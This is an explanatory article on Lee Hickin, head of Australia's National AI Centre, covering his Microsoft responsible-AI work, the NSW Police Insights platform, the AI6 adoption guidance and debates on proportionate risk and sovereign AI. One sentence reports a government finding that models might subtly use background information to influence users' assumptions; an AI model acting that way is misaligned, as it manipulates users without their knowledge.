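# Lee Hickin on responsible AI adoption and Australian AI policy

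## Who is Lee Hickin, and what did Hickin say about responsible AI at Microsoft?

Lee Hickin is the executive director of the National AI Centre (NAIC), the Australian government body that supports the safe adoption of artificial intelligence. He joined in 2025 from Microsoft, where his last job was in AI policy and responsible AI, meaning the principles and internal checks an organisation uses to try to make its AI fair, safe, transparent and accountable. *Partnering to do Good Things with AI* (Hickin, 2026), which he signed as executive director on 20 August, announced a partnership with Good Things Australia intended to keep people from falling behind as technology changes.

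The National AI Centre advises and supports organisations but does not enforce rules. Its website offers guidance, tools, templates and practical examples, including for small businesses that have barely started with AI. The federal government founded the Centre in 2021 as part of a A$124.1 million AI Action Plan and placed it in Data61, the digital arm of the national science agency, CSIRO. Its original role was to coordinate the country's AI expertise and help small and medium firms overcome obstacles to using AI, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The National Artificial Intelligence Centre is launched*. Stela Solar became the first director in January 2022 and, like Hickin, came from Microsoft, where Solar had been global director of AI sales strategy.

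Solar left in 2024. That year the government moved the Centre from CSIRO to the industry department, with A$21.6 million over four years to "reshape" it, as iTnews reported in *"Reshaped" National AI Centre to be run by ex-Microsoft Australia CTO*. That is about A$5.4 million a year, which is modest for a body whose audience is the whole economy.

### Career and appointment

Hickin earned a degree in business and information technology at Bournemouth University in England. He worked as a software engineer at Tivoli and IBM and as a security architect at RSA Security. The dates that follow come from Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Hickin worked at Microsoft from 2005 to 2015, where his jobs included security specialist and product manager for the "internet of things" (networked everyday devices and sensors). He then spent two years at Amazon Web Services in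 business development for the Asia-Pacific region. He returned to Microsoft in 2018 as chief technology officer for Australia and became its AI policy lead for Asia in 2023.

iTnews puts the two Microsoft periods at 18 years together. A larger figure is also in circulation: Place (2026), in a profile for the Institute of Community Directors, gives Hickin 35 years at Microsoft. That cannot be right, since the dates leave no room for it, and the official biography counts a little over 30 years for the entire career. The biography on IPAA ACT's *Lee Hickin* page, which the Canberra branch of the public administrators' institute publishes, mentions technical, sales and business development roles. Hickin's background, then, is in building, securing and selling technology, and not in AI research or in law.

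Hickin also advised governments while working in industry. Startup Daily's *Artificial intelligence expert Lee Hickin departs Microsoft* (2025) lists contributions to the federal AI Action Plan, a committee of AI Verify (Singapore's programme for testing AI systems against governance principles) and a New South Wales government AI committee. He also worked with the National AI Centre on an AI safety standard before he led the centre.

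Ed Husic, then the industry minister, announced the appointment on LinkedIn in mid-March 2025 and called Hickin "an ideal fit", citing his 30 years of commercial experience and his work on AI policy with governments. Hickin wrote that he had "long been an advocate for the positive potential for AI". Information Age judged him a safe choice for a government that had not decided how strictly to regulate AI, because he had urged companies to adopt AI and had audited AI systems for risk.

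### Responsible AI as Hickin presented it

Hickin's case for responsible AI at Microsoft was mostly practical. An early slide in *Responsible AI at Microsoft*, a June 2024 talk (Hickin, 2024), is headed "We cannot realize the value of AI without trust." People who distrust a system will refuse or resist it, and whatever good it might have done is lost. The slide supports this with two figures from a 2023 survey by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Queensland, with the accounting firm KPMG. It found that 73% of people were concerned about the risks of AI, and 75% would be more willing to trust AI if there were mechanisms to assure its ethical use. The figures are more than three years old and record what people said they would do, but they show what Hickin thought the problem was. On this view, public worry is a reason to build better assurance, which then makes wider use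 possible.

Hickin had held a version of this view for years. In May 2020, he was chairing Microsoft's Australian Responsible AI Ethics Committee, which advised customers and governments on ethical questions about data and AI. In *Trust & collaboration in a digital world* (2020), an interview that RMIT University in Melbourne published after a webinar, he described working to keep trust at the centre of governments' COVID-19 responses. Officials wanted data to track and manage the disease. Hickin was concerned about whether people could trust the data and the machines, and whether the technology might compromise the privacy that Indigenous, remote and city communities each expected.

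In the same interview, he said machines ought to "augment, but not to replace" people at work. He compared AI to the wheel and the spear, and suggested that earlier industrial leaps may have taken away five opportunities but created 15. He gave no source for the ratio, which is best taken as a figure of speech. He was confident partly because machine learning was limited at the time. He said a small child can recognise cats after seeing a few pictures, while a model needs thousands. That was a fair description in 2020, but it is weak support for a lasting view about jobs.

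Hickin set out a more ambitious purpose for AI in a livestream for the Committee for Economic Development of Australia (CEDA), a policy think tank. According to CEDA's *The greatest value of AI lies in areas of society with greatest need*, he argued that AI would have its largest effect on the big problems of communities and countries, but that this required everybody to have access to it. He called this the democratisation of AI, meaning tools simple enough for people who are not data scientists and have no high-end computers. He also thought investment in AI skills went too heavily to the technical side, when boards, ministers and service workers needed to understand what AI could ethically do and where its limits lay.

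At the event, Hickin named restrictions on sharing data as one of the greatest limits on AI for good, in Australia and worldwide. He also warned that the data used to train AI models are often old and carry the biases of the time they were collected, and that a model can drift as new data change what it has learned. Sharing more data gives a model more to learn from, but it also lets people use biased or intrusive datasets for purposes further from the one the data were first provided for. Michelle Perugini, who ran the health AI company Presagen and also spoke at the event, said privacy and ownership rules in medicine make it hard to assemble data diverse enough to build a sound system.

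By 2024 Hickin was presenting a full corporate system for responsible AI, with Microsoft's board and executives at the top and an Office of Responsible AI working with the research, policy and engineering teams. For generative AI the company followed the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, which has four functions. "Govern" means settling roles and documenting processes. "Map" means finding the risks through impact assessments, privacy and security reviews, and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to expose its faults. "Measure" means testing how common each risk is and how well the remedies work. "Manage" means handling risks once the system is in use, by telling users what they are dealing with, leaving them some control, keeping humans in review and monitoring the system over time. Software also screened the user's request before it reached the model and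 the answer before the user saw it, and the developer's standing instructions shaped the request.

Microsoft put some projects through a further check, which it called the "sensitive uses" process. It applied where an AI system could affect a person's legal rights or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights.

Another slide, titled "Responsible AI is a shared responsibility", showed developers, who build or train AI systems, alongside deployers, who use them in their work. Sharing responsibility is sensible because a developer cannot foresee every use and a deployer usually cannot inspect how a model works. But the slide does not divide the duties between them, and people argue about that division in disputes over harm.

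Hickin's talk also covered global AI governance. The slides draw on Microsoft's own publication on the subject and compare AI with nuclear energy, aviation and finance, fields that already have international bodies. The proposed steps include requiring companies to notify governments when they develop a highly capable model, and licensing the firms that supply computing power. The Microsoft position Hickin presented in 2024 therefore included some government oversight. That year he also told a Malaysian roundtable that AI needs both guardrails and flexibility. Microsoft has since reworked its Responsible AI Standard, as Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report*.

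### The NSW Police Insights platform

A police project in New South Wales shows how well these principles worked in practice when Hickin had both a commercial interest and a public advisory role.

The New South Wales Police Force gathers and searches evidence on a platform called Insights. In 2021 Microsoft's *NSW Police cuts to the chase with cloud and cognitive capabilities* announced that the force had added the company's machine learning services to the platform. The software transcribes recorded interviews and labels objects in video, so detectives can search hours of footage for a vehicle, a backpack or a tie, then map a person's movements. In one murder and assault investigation it took in 14,000 pieces of CCTV in five hours, which Microsoft said detectives would have needed months to analyse. Microsoft's *NSW Police steals a march on criminal activity* also lists body-worn cameras,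 dashcams and emergency calls as sources of police data. For the inquiry into the 2019–20 bushfires, police also overlaid the phone locations of suspected arsonists.

Hickin, then the company's national technology officer, called it a privilege to work with the police on the project. He said the system would speed up the analysis of evidence and was a clear case of AI "being used for the good of the entire community".

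Microsoft said the design of Insights put ethics "front and centre" and that the system did not use facial recognition, in keeping with the company's June 2020 decision not to sell that technology to US police. Raj Bhaskaran, the lead architect of Insights at NSW Police, said his team had tested and trained the services extensively to avoid bias, as iTnews reported in *NSW Police runs AI over evidence using Microsoft Azure*. Microsoft also said its Office of Responsible AI had reviewed many AI products for their effect on human rights, but the announcement contains no finding about Insights.

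Hickin was by then also a member of the state's AI committee. iTnews' *NSW govt names inaugural AI committee members* lists 11 people, with the state's chief data scientist, Ian Oppermann, in the chair and the human rights commissioner, Edward Santow, among the rest. They were to help write an assurance framework for rating the risk of government AI projects and to advise agencies on managing that risk. (Sources call the body variously the AI Advisory, Review or Assurance Committee; Information Age, which gives Hickin four years on it, uses "AI Review Committee".)

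In November 2021, some months after Hickin's praise, the committee met the police and raised a concern that people who spend time in areas with more crime could be over-represented in Insights' surveillance feeds, which would make them more likely to become suspects. Biometric Update's *NSW Police abandons Cognitec's facial recognition* summarises this concern from a report in The Saturday Paper, a national weekly. The committee also recommended guidelines for the secondary use of Insights data, which means reusing evidence from investigations to prevent crime.

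The concern applies even if the software labels every backpack correctly. If most of the footage comes from a few suburbs, most of the people it finds will live in or pass through those suburbs, and innocent residents will come to police attention more often than innocent people elsewhere. Leaving out facial recognition does not change this. Hickin himself described a similar problem to CEDA, in which data carry the bias of how they were collected. The advice on secondary use was also to limit the kind of data reuse that he had wanted to make easier.

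The severity of the committee's judgement is less certain. The committee does not publish its reports, and its concerns became public only through a freedom of information request, according to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *The Brave New and Inaccurate World of Artificial Intelligence Policing*. Thorpe (2026) gives the strongest version in *Transparency is not a luxury in police AI*, published by the campaign group Digital Rights Watch, writing that the committee had found the system neither fair nor accurate. The Saturday Paper's *NSW Police Force's use of AI raised watchdog concerns* is more cautious, saying that use of the tool "could bias" investigations and prevention efforts. The milder wording is safer because it comes from the newspaper that broke the story. Information Age (2025) quotes the committee warning police about accuracy, but that warning is about facial recognition.

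Accounts also differ on whether Insights uses other forms of biometric recognition. Information Age reported that legal academics worried about its biometric models, which carry a higher risk of misidentifying minorities, and Biometric Update lists biometric recognition among Insights' features. In Microsoft's longer account, Gordon Dunsford, the police technology chief, describes gait recognition only as something AI might do later.

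Microsoft's internal audits could have settled some of this. Information Age reported that the Office of Responsible AI had assessed the platform's risks, and that Hickin refused to release the audits or even a summary. The magazine gives no reason for the refusal, and there may have been ordinary ones, such as client confidentiality or the security of police methods. The refusal is still hard to reconcile with the argument from trust, because Hickin had presented assurance on a slide as the way to win the public over. A private audit may well improve a product, but people outside the company can't know whether it did. A tool that helps police find suspects also seems a clear example of a system that can affect a person's legal rights, and Microsoft's rules, at least as Hickin described them in 2024, called for the most care with such systems.

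Hickin was promoting a Microsoft product while he sat on the committee that reviewed it. According to Information Age, he also headed Microsoft's responsible AI office for Australia and New Zealand, the regional arm of the unit that carried out the audits. The magazine presents the overlap between his roles as a sign of how hard it is to balance innovation against risk, and does not accuse him of impropriety. It does not report whether he took part in the committee's discussion of Insights or recused himself. His membership did not stop the committee from criticising his employer's product, but the press coverage does not explain how the state managed the overlap.

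That coverage also includes no direct answer to the committee from Microsoft or the police. Bhaskaran's assurance about bias came before the November meeting. The police later built up their own oversight. According to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *NSW Police Stop Using Ineffective and Racially Biased Facial Recognition Identification System*, the police minister, Yasmin Catley, said in April 2025 that the force had set up an ethics board for AI and emerging biometrics in August 2022, with members including police commanders and two independent experts. She said the force adopted ethics principles in 2023, although the ethical framework does not require compliance. More recently, the force began recruiting a manager for an AI centre that will review risk assessments and oversee vendors, as iTnews reported in *NSW Police to set up AI centre*. None of these reports links the measures to the warning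 about Insights.

The state committee still exists, and agencies must now refer high-risk systems to it, though its advice is not binding. Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee* page no longer lists Hickin as a member. Santow now chairs the committee, and its members include an assistant commissioner of the NSW Police who also chairs the force's AI ethics board.

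## What does the National AI Centre tell organisations to do?

The Guidance for AI Adoption, or AI6, has been the core of the National AI Centre's advice since 21 October 2025. It sets out six practices for organisations that use or build AI. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025) includes a short video in which Hickin introduces the guidance. He says that "earning trust through responsible use is essential" to getting the benefits of AI, and that the Centre and industry streamlined ten earlier guardrails into the six practices.

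The ten guardrails came from the Voluntary AI Safety Standard of September 2024. In Australian policy, a guardrail is a stated requirement on those who build or use AI, such as testing a system or keeping a human in control of it. Hickin presented the shorter list, but according to the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), work on a new version began in late 2024, some months before he arrived. Specialists had found the standard useful for checking their procedures, but most of industry, especially small firms, wanted something shorter that people without technical training could act on.

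### From ten guardrails to six practices

The six practices are:

1. Decide who is accountable. A senior leader owns AI governance, and the organisation writes an AI policy.
2. Understand impacts and plan accordingly. The organisation works out whom a system may affect and gives those people a way to complain.
3. Measure and manage risks. Staff screen each use of AI and assess the risky ones properly.
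4. Share essential information. The organisation keeps a register of its AI systems and tells people when they are dealing with AI.
5. Test and monitor. Testing starts before launch and monitoring continues afterwards, with data and security controls alongside.
6. Maintain human control. Somebody can pause, override or shut down the system.

The table shows the ten guardrails from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The 10 guardrails* beside the practices that took over their content.

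| Guardrail (2024), shortened | Practice (2025) | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set up and publish an accountability process | 1 | "Publish" has gone from the heading |
| 2. Manage risks | 3 | Assessors also consider the consequences of not using AI |
| 3. Protect systems and govern data | 5 | Merged with testing |
| 4. Test and monitor | 5 | Less detail on pass marks and test reports |
| 5. Enable human control | 6, partly 1 | New clauses on retiring a system |
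| 6. Tell people about AI decisions, interactions and content | 4 | Detail on AI-generated content moved to a separate guide |
| 7. Let affected people challenge uses and outcomes | 2 | No heading of its own |
| 8. Share information along the supply chain | 1 and 4 | Split in two |
| 9. Keep records so that third parties can assess compliance | 4, partly others | Became mainly a register |
| 10. Engage stakeholders | 2 | Merged with complaints |

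The new guidance is shorter, with 74 numbered clauses in its full version compared with 116 in the old standard, even though it covers more kinds of organisation. Most of the old duties remain in some form, but several are weaker or harder to find.

Record keeping changed the most. Guardrail 9 was meant to let outsiders check whether an organisation was doing what it claimed. The new register still records each system's purpose, data, test results, risks and accountable people, and the Centre still wants it to support future assessments, but outside checking is no longer a headline practice. For the clauses on document versions and auditable monitoring logs, the Centre's table matching old clauses to new ones refers readers to an introductory passage on record keeping that the PDF does not contain.

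The guidance on testing also became less detailed. Under guardrail 4, an organisation was to write a measurable pass mark for each harm it had identified, justify it, and keep it in a registry. Now it is to define "clear acceptance criteria" and document the tests. The new guidance is easier to follow, but an organisation can also more easily satisfy it with vague criteria.

The guidance now covers supply chain duties in practice 1, which deals with who is accountable for what, and practice 4, which deals with what information the parties share. Under most guardrails, the old standard had boxes of procurement advice on what buyers should agree with suppliers and put in contracts. The new guidance drops the boxes, although industry had asked for more guidance on procurement, but keeps a clause on contracts. It reduces regular reviews of supplier arrangements to an entry for review dates in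 the register.

The guidance dropped the standard's separate heading for contesting decisions, but organisations should still let people raise concerns, challenge a decision and ask for a remedy, and should make somebody accountable for handling the requests. In the beginners' version, this is among the first things to do. Neither the standard nor the guidance creates a new legal right, so anyone badly affected by an AI system depends on the organisation having followed the advice, or on existing law.

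In 2024, guardrail 2 included a warning against letting the benefits of AI obscure its possible harms. The new version drops the warning and tells assessors to also consider the consequences of *not* deploying a system. Doing without AI can cause real harm, for instance if a clinic misses disease that software would have caught. But a manager who already wants a system can now include such harm in the risk assessment without being warned against overlooking the harms of the system itself.

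The Centre also added material, mostly for developers. The 2024 standard focused on deployers, while the full version of the guidance covers both and marks the clauses that apply particularly to developers. Under the guidance, developers should give deployers test results, known limitations and a way to report faults. Those who build general-purpose models should run more extensive safety evaluations as a model's capabilities grow, including tests of whether it helps with cyberattacks or provides information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. New clauses cover when to shut a system down and how to keep essential work going without it.

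The restructuring also separated the advice from a proposal to make guardrails law. The first nine voluntary guardrails closely matched the proposed mandatory ones, according to the National AI Centre's *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024), so a firm that followed them was preparing for likely legislation. The six practices do not correspond to the proposed mandatory guardrails in this way.

### Two versions and three tools

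The shorter version of the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption*, called "foundations", is for teams that are new to AI governance or use AI only in low-risk ways. Each practice has a few "getting started" actions and some "next steps". The Centre tells readers to work through all six practices but not to attempt everything at once. Sorting out responsibilities with suppliers is a next step, which is a little awkward because a small firm buys nearly all its AI. Asking a supplier for proof of testing is a getting started action.

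The longer version, "implementation guidance", is for governance professionals and technical experts, and for organisations with mature systems or high-risk uses. Gradient Institute, which works on responsible AI, says in *New Guidance for AI Adoption* that it developed the foundations and supporting templates with the Centre. The institute also offers to help organisations put the guidance into practice.

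The guidance comes with three tools: a template for an AI policy, a template for the register, and a screening tool of seven yes-or-no questions to use before a full risk assessment. The register should include AI embedded in other products, such as human resources software. If every screening answer is no, the organisation continues with its normal procedures. If any answer is yes, the National AI Centre's *AI screening questions* (2026) recommends consulting senior leaders or a governance committee before detailed planning.

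### An invented example: one firm, two uses

Suppose a firm of 30 people uses AI to transcribe its meetings and now wants to use it to rank job applicants. The answers below reflect one reasonable reading of the questions.

| Screening question, shortened | Transcribing meetings | Ranking applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system handle personal, sensitive or confidential information? | Yes | Yes |
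| Does it deal directly with end users without meaningful oversight? | No | No, if staff handle all contact |
| Does it act autonomously at scale, or would people struggle to intervene? | No | No, if a person reads every application |
| Does it affect decisions about vulnerable, marginalised or underrepresented people? | No | Yes |
| Does it work in a regulated area or have legal effects on individuals? | No | Yes |
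| Would harm from a wrong decision be hard to contest, reverse or redress? | No | Yes |
| Does it have many purposes, or could users easily adapt it to others? | Yes, if a general-purpose language model runs it | Yes, on the same condition |

Transcription gets two yeses and ranking gets five, but both lead to the advice to consult, because one yes is enough. The Centre wants screening to keep unimportant uses from overwhelming an organisation's governance. Yet nearly any tool that handles office documents gets a yes on the first question, and nearly any tool built on a large language model gets a yes on the last, so most of what a small firm would buy in 2026 gets flagged. The firm has to look at which questions it answered yes to, because the screening tool gives no score. The firm may adapt the questions to its own circumstances.

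The two uses differ more clearly under the six practices. For accountability, one director can be responsible for AI governance and sign the policy for both uses, but the ranking system also needs a named person who understands it well enough to refuse to use it.

A colleague who is misquoted in a meeting transcript can ask for a correction, but job applicants are outside the firm and may never learn why they heard nothing. The firm should ask which groups the ranking might mark down and give rejected applicants a way to have a person review their application. The Centre warns that a biased shortlisting system could unfairly reject hundreds of qualified candidates before anyone notices.

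For transcription, the risk assessment is mostly about confidentiality: where the recordings go, who can read them, and whether the supplier trains its models on them. Ranking needs a full assessment, a plan to reduce the risks, and a willingness to conclude that they are unacceptable. Anti-discrimination law already applies to hiring, whether or not the firm follows the guidance, and new privacy provisions on some automated decisions start on 10 December 2026.

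The firm should list both systems in the register. It should tell people in a meeting that software is transcribing it, and tell applicants that AI will help rank them. It should also be able to explain a result to an applicant, with more detail when more is at stake.

The small firm is likely to struggle with testing. It can check a few transcripts against the recordings, including some of speakers with different accents. But it can't easily test a ranking system for bias, because it may hire only a handful of people a year and won't know the ethnicity or disability status of most applicants. It has to rely on the supplier's evidence or pay an independent tester. The Centre suggests considering independent testing for uses that screening has flagged.

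Human control is simple for transcription, where somebody reads the minutes before they go out. Hiring calls for mandatory human review. If the manager reads only the top ten applications on the list, the software has in effect rejected everyone else, and the third answer in the table changes to yes. The reviewer also has to see low-ranked applications, which takes some of the time the system was meant to save.

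The firm can handle transcription with the foundations alone. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use, so the firm needs the longer guidance for that, which the Centre wrote for specialists that a business of 30 people probably does not employ.

### Why Hickin wanted simpler advice

Hickin (2026) explained the Centre's thinking in *A new front door for AI in Australia* on 7 May 2026, when the Centre launched its website, ai.gov.au. The Centre had learned from industry that uncertainty about how much governance AI needed was one of the biggest obstacles for many people. People also struggled to tell which capabilities were worth paying for. Hickin wanted the site to filter the many conflicting views on AI into practical resources for companies, charities and First Nations businesses. Some of the content came from the Safe AI Adoption Model, a consortium project funded by the industry department.

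On this view, uncertainty leads cautious firms to do nothing, because they imagine that responsible AI requires a legal department, and careless firms to go ahead without checks. A short list and a screening tool could help both, and they fit Hickin's wider argument that the level of care should match the possible harm.

The Centre's own survey only partly supports the diagnosis. *AI adoption insights* (Saadeldin, 2026) reports results for small and medium businesses from December 2025 to February 2026. Of those not adopting AI, about 65% distrusted its decisions or strongly preferred to keep humans in control, 54% said it was not relevant to their business, and 19% said they did not know how to use it. Clearer safeguards might reassure those who distrust AI, and simpler instructions might help those who don't know how to use it, but neither gives businesses that see no use for AI a reason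 to adopt it.

### Do organisations follow it?

No one appears to have published a count of the organisations that follow the six practices, or an evaluation comparing firms that did and did not use the guidance. The available surveys show how common responsible practices are, but not whether the guidance made them more common.

Organisations' use of responsible AI practices was poor before the Centre published its guidance. The Responsible AI Index, which the Centre sponsors, came out two months earlier, in August 2025. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025 Executive Summary* (2025) reports a survey of 418 people responsible for AI in their organisations. Of these, 78% agreed with statements about ethical AI, but only 29% had put the relevant practices in place. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) covered only organisations with 20 or more employees,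 so it left out the smallest businesses, which the foundations are partly meant for. Among firms with 20 to 99 employees, confidence in responsible AI had fallen.

A later set of results shows which practices organisations neglect. Nearly 250 organisations completed an online self-assessment and scored 44 out of 100 on average, as reported in Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net*. Just over half (53%) had engaged their leaders on responsible AI, and 45% had a risk or governance committee. Far fewer had controls for a system already in use:

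- 21% had a way for members of the public harmed by an AI system to seek a remedy.
- 20% had robust processes for detecting unintended consequences, new risks and model drift.
- 17% had oversight suited to systems that learn or act autonomously.

Only 32% reviewed their data and algorithms for bias. These controls correspond to practices 2, 5 and 6. The invented firm would need them before ranking applicants, though building a working complaints process is much harder than appointing a committee.

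Fifth Quadrant treats the score of 44 as nationally representative because the index, scored the same way, gave 43. The similar scores offer some support for this, but organisations that choose to assess themselves are probably more interested in the subject than most, and the firm does not report how many had used the guidance. It also calls the new guidance more prescriptive than the old standard, which is true of the clauses on shutting systems down but hardly of those on testing.

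Smaller businesses show a similar pattern. In the survey that Saadeldin reported, about half of those using AI checked its output before it could affect customers. Far fewer told customers about their use of AI or had a formal process for complaints. Adoption was 43% for the quarter, down from 45% in the previous one, so the guidance had not led to a surge in AI use in its first few months. That is a short period, and adoption is a poor test of the guidance anyway, because a firm that follows it carefully may decide not to use an AI system.

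The figures fit the criticism that organisations endorse voluntary practices but leave the costly ones undone. Hickin does not appear to have answered this criticism publicly. Saadeldin's article comes closest to a reply from the Centre. In it, Saadeldin acknowledges the gap in dealings with customers, warns that it will probably create risk for the businesses themselves, and proposes more practical, accessible support, including help with safeguards proportionate to how AI is used.

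Support of that kind may need to include money. A federal parliamentary committee found in November 2026 that small and medium businesses want to use AI more but lack the capacity and funds, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Angad Soin, who runs the accounting software company Xero in Australia and New Zealand, told the same outlet that small businesses lack the time and resources to test new tools and train staff. He suggested vouchers, partly funded by government, for AI tools that have already been vetted, according to Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps*. Xero sells software to small businesses and might gain from such a scheme. Still, central vetting would address a problem that a shorter checklist cannot, because a firm of 30 people has no good way to test a ranking system for bias, even if the Centre explains clearly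 that it should.

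## How does Hickin weigh the risks of AI against the gains from using it?

Hickin thinks Australians have heard too much about the dangers of AI and too little about what they could do with it. He made this argument most fully in the interview Place published in May 2026, after a Melbourne conference on technology for charities.

Hickin said he took the job because Australia was missing a big opportunity, and because the Centre "was focused on risks and rules" and said little to the public about AI's potential. He wanted to "rebalance that conversation" so that people would still recognise the risks, but in proportion, and would also hear what they could gain by managing them well.

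By proportionality, Hickin means matching the care taken over a use of AI to the harm it could do. His example was a farmer who wants AI to help work out how much feed and water the farm needs and roster backpackers for the season. That farmer is not going to endanger humanity, and a leak of the farm's data would not cause a national security incident.

Hickin said that using AI carries risk, but that there is "probably a bigger risk in not embracing the opportunity". People in companies may fear losing their jobs or getting something wrong, but he found that people in charities were more afraid of letting somebody down because the work did not get done.

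Hickin calls himself a "tech optimist", and Place reports that he thinks the risks can be overblown. But he takes unease about AI seriously. He wrote in his May blog post that every leap in technology brings equal fear and excitement, and AI perhaps more so because it encroaches on the human ability to think.

Hickin's account of the Centre is only partly fair. Its best-known product when he arrived was a safety standard, but the government had founded it to help smaller firms overcome obstacles to using AI, and it was already doing some of that work. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australian AI Adoption Tracker report shows business harnessing AI*, which quotes him as he took up the role, mentions a monthly survey of adoption and a beginners' course that the Centre offered through TAFE NSW, the state's vocational college.

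Rules and opportunity are also less opposed than Hickin made them sound. He has named uncertainty about governance as one of the main things holding people back, and a clear rule can remove it. *AI, Productivity, and Australia's Choice of Regulatory Framework* (2025), a paper from the University of Technology Sydney and the economic research institute e61, argues that firms have less reason to invest in data, skills and reorganisation when they cannot tell what policy will be in a few years. The paper adds that some kinds of regulation support productivity better than others.

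### The limits of proportionality

Proportionality is good advice for a deployer with little time. A farmer who had to govern a feed calculator as strictly as a hospital governs a diagnostic system would probably stop using the calculator, which would make nobody safer.

The uses in the farming example carry different risks, though. Feed and water calculations concern animals and land, but rostering involves personal information about workers, many of them young, on temporary visas and unsure of their rights. Under the Centre's screening questions, the answer for rostering would be yes on personal information and quite possibly yes on vulnerable people. Proportionality therefore has to apply to each use separately rather than to farming as a whole.

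It is also somewhat unclear what the care should be proportionate to. In its summary of a 2026 podcast interview with Hickin, the Australian Industry Group, an employers' association, describes governance that fits an organisation's size and capability as well as its risk. These criteria can conflict. A firm of 30 people that ranks job applicants badly does as much harm to each rejected applicant as a bank would. It owes applicants the same care, even though its size affects what it can afford to do about the problem.

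The larger difficulty is harms that do not come from any one use of AI. Those Hickin listed ranged from existential risk, the possibility that AI wipes out humanity, to bias, harm to disadvantaged communities, and AI that dismisses a culture or flattens it through a kind of Americanisation. He called the concerns other than existential risk "probably more real". He acknowledged them, saying "I see that", and then turned to the farmer.

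The farmer example does not address concerns about cultural flattening or existential risk. If AI flattens culture, it will be because millions of people let the same few models draft their letters, lessons and advertisements, and each of those uses would pass as low-risk. People who worry about existential risk worry about the most capable systems and the companies that build them, so the harmlessness of a farm roster is no evidence either way. Hickin gave no estimate of the existential danger and no argument that it is small, beyond his remark that other harms are probably more real.

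Some harms come from the model itself, however simple the task. In October 2026 the federal government released more than 100 pages of findings on AI safety. According to The Queenslander's *Business lobby looks beyond the hype and risks of AI* (2026), one finding was that even models working correctly might use background information to subtly influence what their users assume. A farmer who asks a model about feed cannot see this influence in the answer.

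Small harms can also add up. If a few thousand farms took irrigation advice from the same model, and it slightly overestimated what crops need, each farm would waste a little water and could reasonably rate the use as low-risk, but the river they share would lose a great deal. Faults can also arise when AI systems interact, and the National AI Centre features research on this risk among AI agents by the AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body.

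Hickin acknowledged that data sovereignty for First Nations organisations, meaning control over the data about their own people and communities, still needs to be resolved, but he did not say how. A risk assessment by a single deployer is poorly suited to this problem because the interest at stake belongs to a community. An organisation may correctly judge that its own use of some records is harmless, while the community loses track of where its information has gone.

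Hickin could offer a good reply, although he did not do so in the interview. Proportionality is advice for people who use AI, and they cannot repair a model. Making every farmer and charity answer for existential risk or cultural drift would put them off useful tools without reducing either danger. Developers and government should be responsible for those risks. Under the same principle, developers must do far more than users, because a fault in a widely used model can do far more harm than a fault in one farm's roster. The Centre's guidance already partly follows this logic by calling for more extensive safety testing of more capable general-purpose models.

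The reply successfully defends the principle only if somebody does the developers' share of the work. The Centre can advise developers but can't compel them.

The strength of Hickin's claim about the risk of *not* using AI depends on who would bear each harm. Charities are his best case, because their clients lose out both when a charity turns down a tool that would let it help more people and when it adopts a bad one. It makes sense to weigh those risks against each other. In a business, the gains go mostly to the owner, while a bad decision may harm a customer or job applicant, and a large gain for the owner does not cancel that harm. The argument against delay is also stronger for a country that fears falling behind than for a small firm such as a café, which can benefit from waiting while others find the faults.

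### Applied AI or Australian models

Hickin sees Australia's national gains from AI in agriculture, biochemistry and medicine, and mining. He named these fields in March 2026 at the launch of a robotics and AI accelerator in Brisbane, as reported in SmartCompany's *Lee Hickin on Why Australia's AI Edge Isn't What You Think* (2026). In these fields Australia has data and knowledge that other countries lack. Mining companies hold decades of geological surveys, farms generate records of yields, soil and weather, and medical researchers manage large clinical datasets. Hickin wanted Australians to use these resources to develop insights they could sell to the world, as well as to raise output at home. According to the Australian Industry Group's summary of his view, the country's biggest opportunity is not to build "the next ChatGPT".

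Cost is the strongest consideration in Hickin's favour. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy, puts the computing bill for world-leading foundation models (the large general-purpose models that other products run on) at hundreds of billions of dollars. In *Australia's sliding doors moment on AI*, Charlton argues that industry expertise and trusted local data count for more in applied AI, where Australian firms already compete well. The Lowy Institute's *Australia doesn't need to win the AI race* similarly advises countries to look for the part of the industry where they can be world-class, whether that is energy, chips, data centres or specialised applications.

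Others think a country without its own AI models leaves itself dependent on foreign infrastructure. In InnovationAus' *Lack of investment has created an 'AI cargo cult' in Australia* (2024), the computer scientist Anton van den Hengel called large language models "core infrastructure to the modern economy" and compared relying on foreign ones to running a business on electricity shipped from the United States. *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra* (Hendry, 2026) reports that local technology companies and AI experts made a similar argument to a Senate committee in October 2026. They wanted the government to build domestic capability from the ground up and not only rely on American companies training their models in Australia. They also urged it to buy from local firms in the national interest, even if that meant bypassing free trade agreements. Some of these witnesses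 would presumably gain from such purchases, but their argument about dependence could still be right.

The government has not entirely ruled out models made in Australia. In the Australian Financial Review's *Australia can be big winner from AI revolution* (2026), the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, counted "training new models here" among the opportunities. But the witnesses were not satisfied, because a model that an American company trains in Sydney still belongs to that company.

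The dispute is about who keeps the money. SmartCompany, not Hickin, warns that if foreign companies own both the models and the platforms that deliver them, much of the value from applying AI to Australian industries may also go abroad. Charlton cites digital services as a precedent. Australians took them up eagerly, and about 71 cents of every dollar spent on digital advertising in the country now goes to Google or Meta. He imagines a foreign monopolist selling AI to employers for just under the cost of the workers it replaces, so the workers lose their jobs, the employers barely gain, and the profit leaves the country.

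Much depends on whether the supplier is a monopolist. If several suppliers offer models of similar quality, a mining company with rare geological data can make them compete for its business and keep most of the gain. If its data and procedures depend so heavily on one supplier's products that it can't leave, that supplier can raise the price. Hickin's strategy is sound if companies can switch suppliers but weak if they can't, and an expensive national model is only one way to avoid that dependence. Contracts that let firms take their data elsewhere would help, as would early customers for local companies. Charlton credits the medical AI company Harrison.ai's success to an Australian radiology network that bought from it before its technology was proven at scale, and he wants buyers to favour Australian firms when the choice is close.

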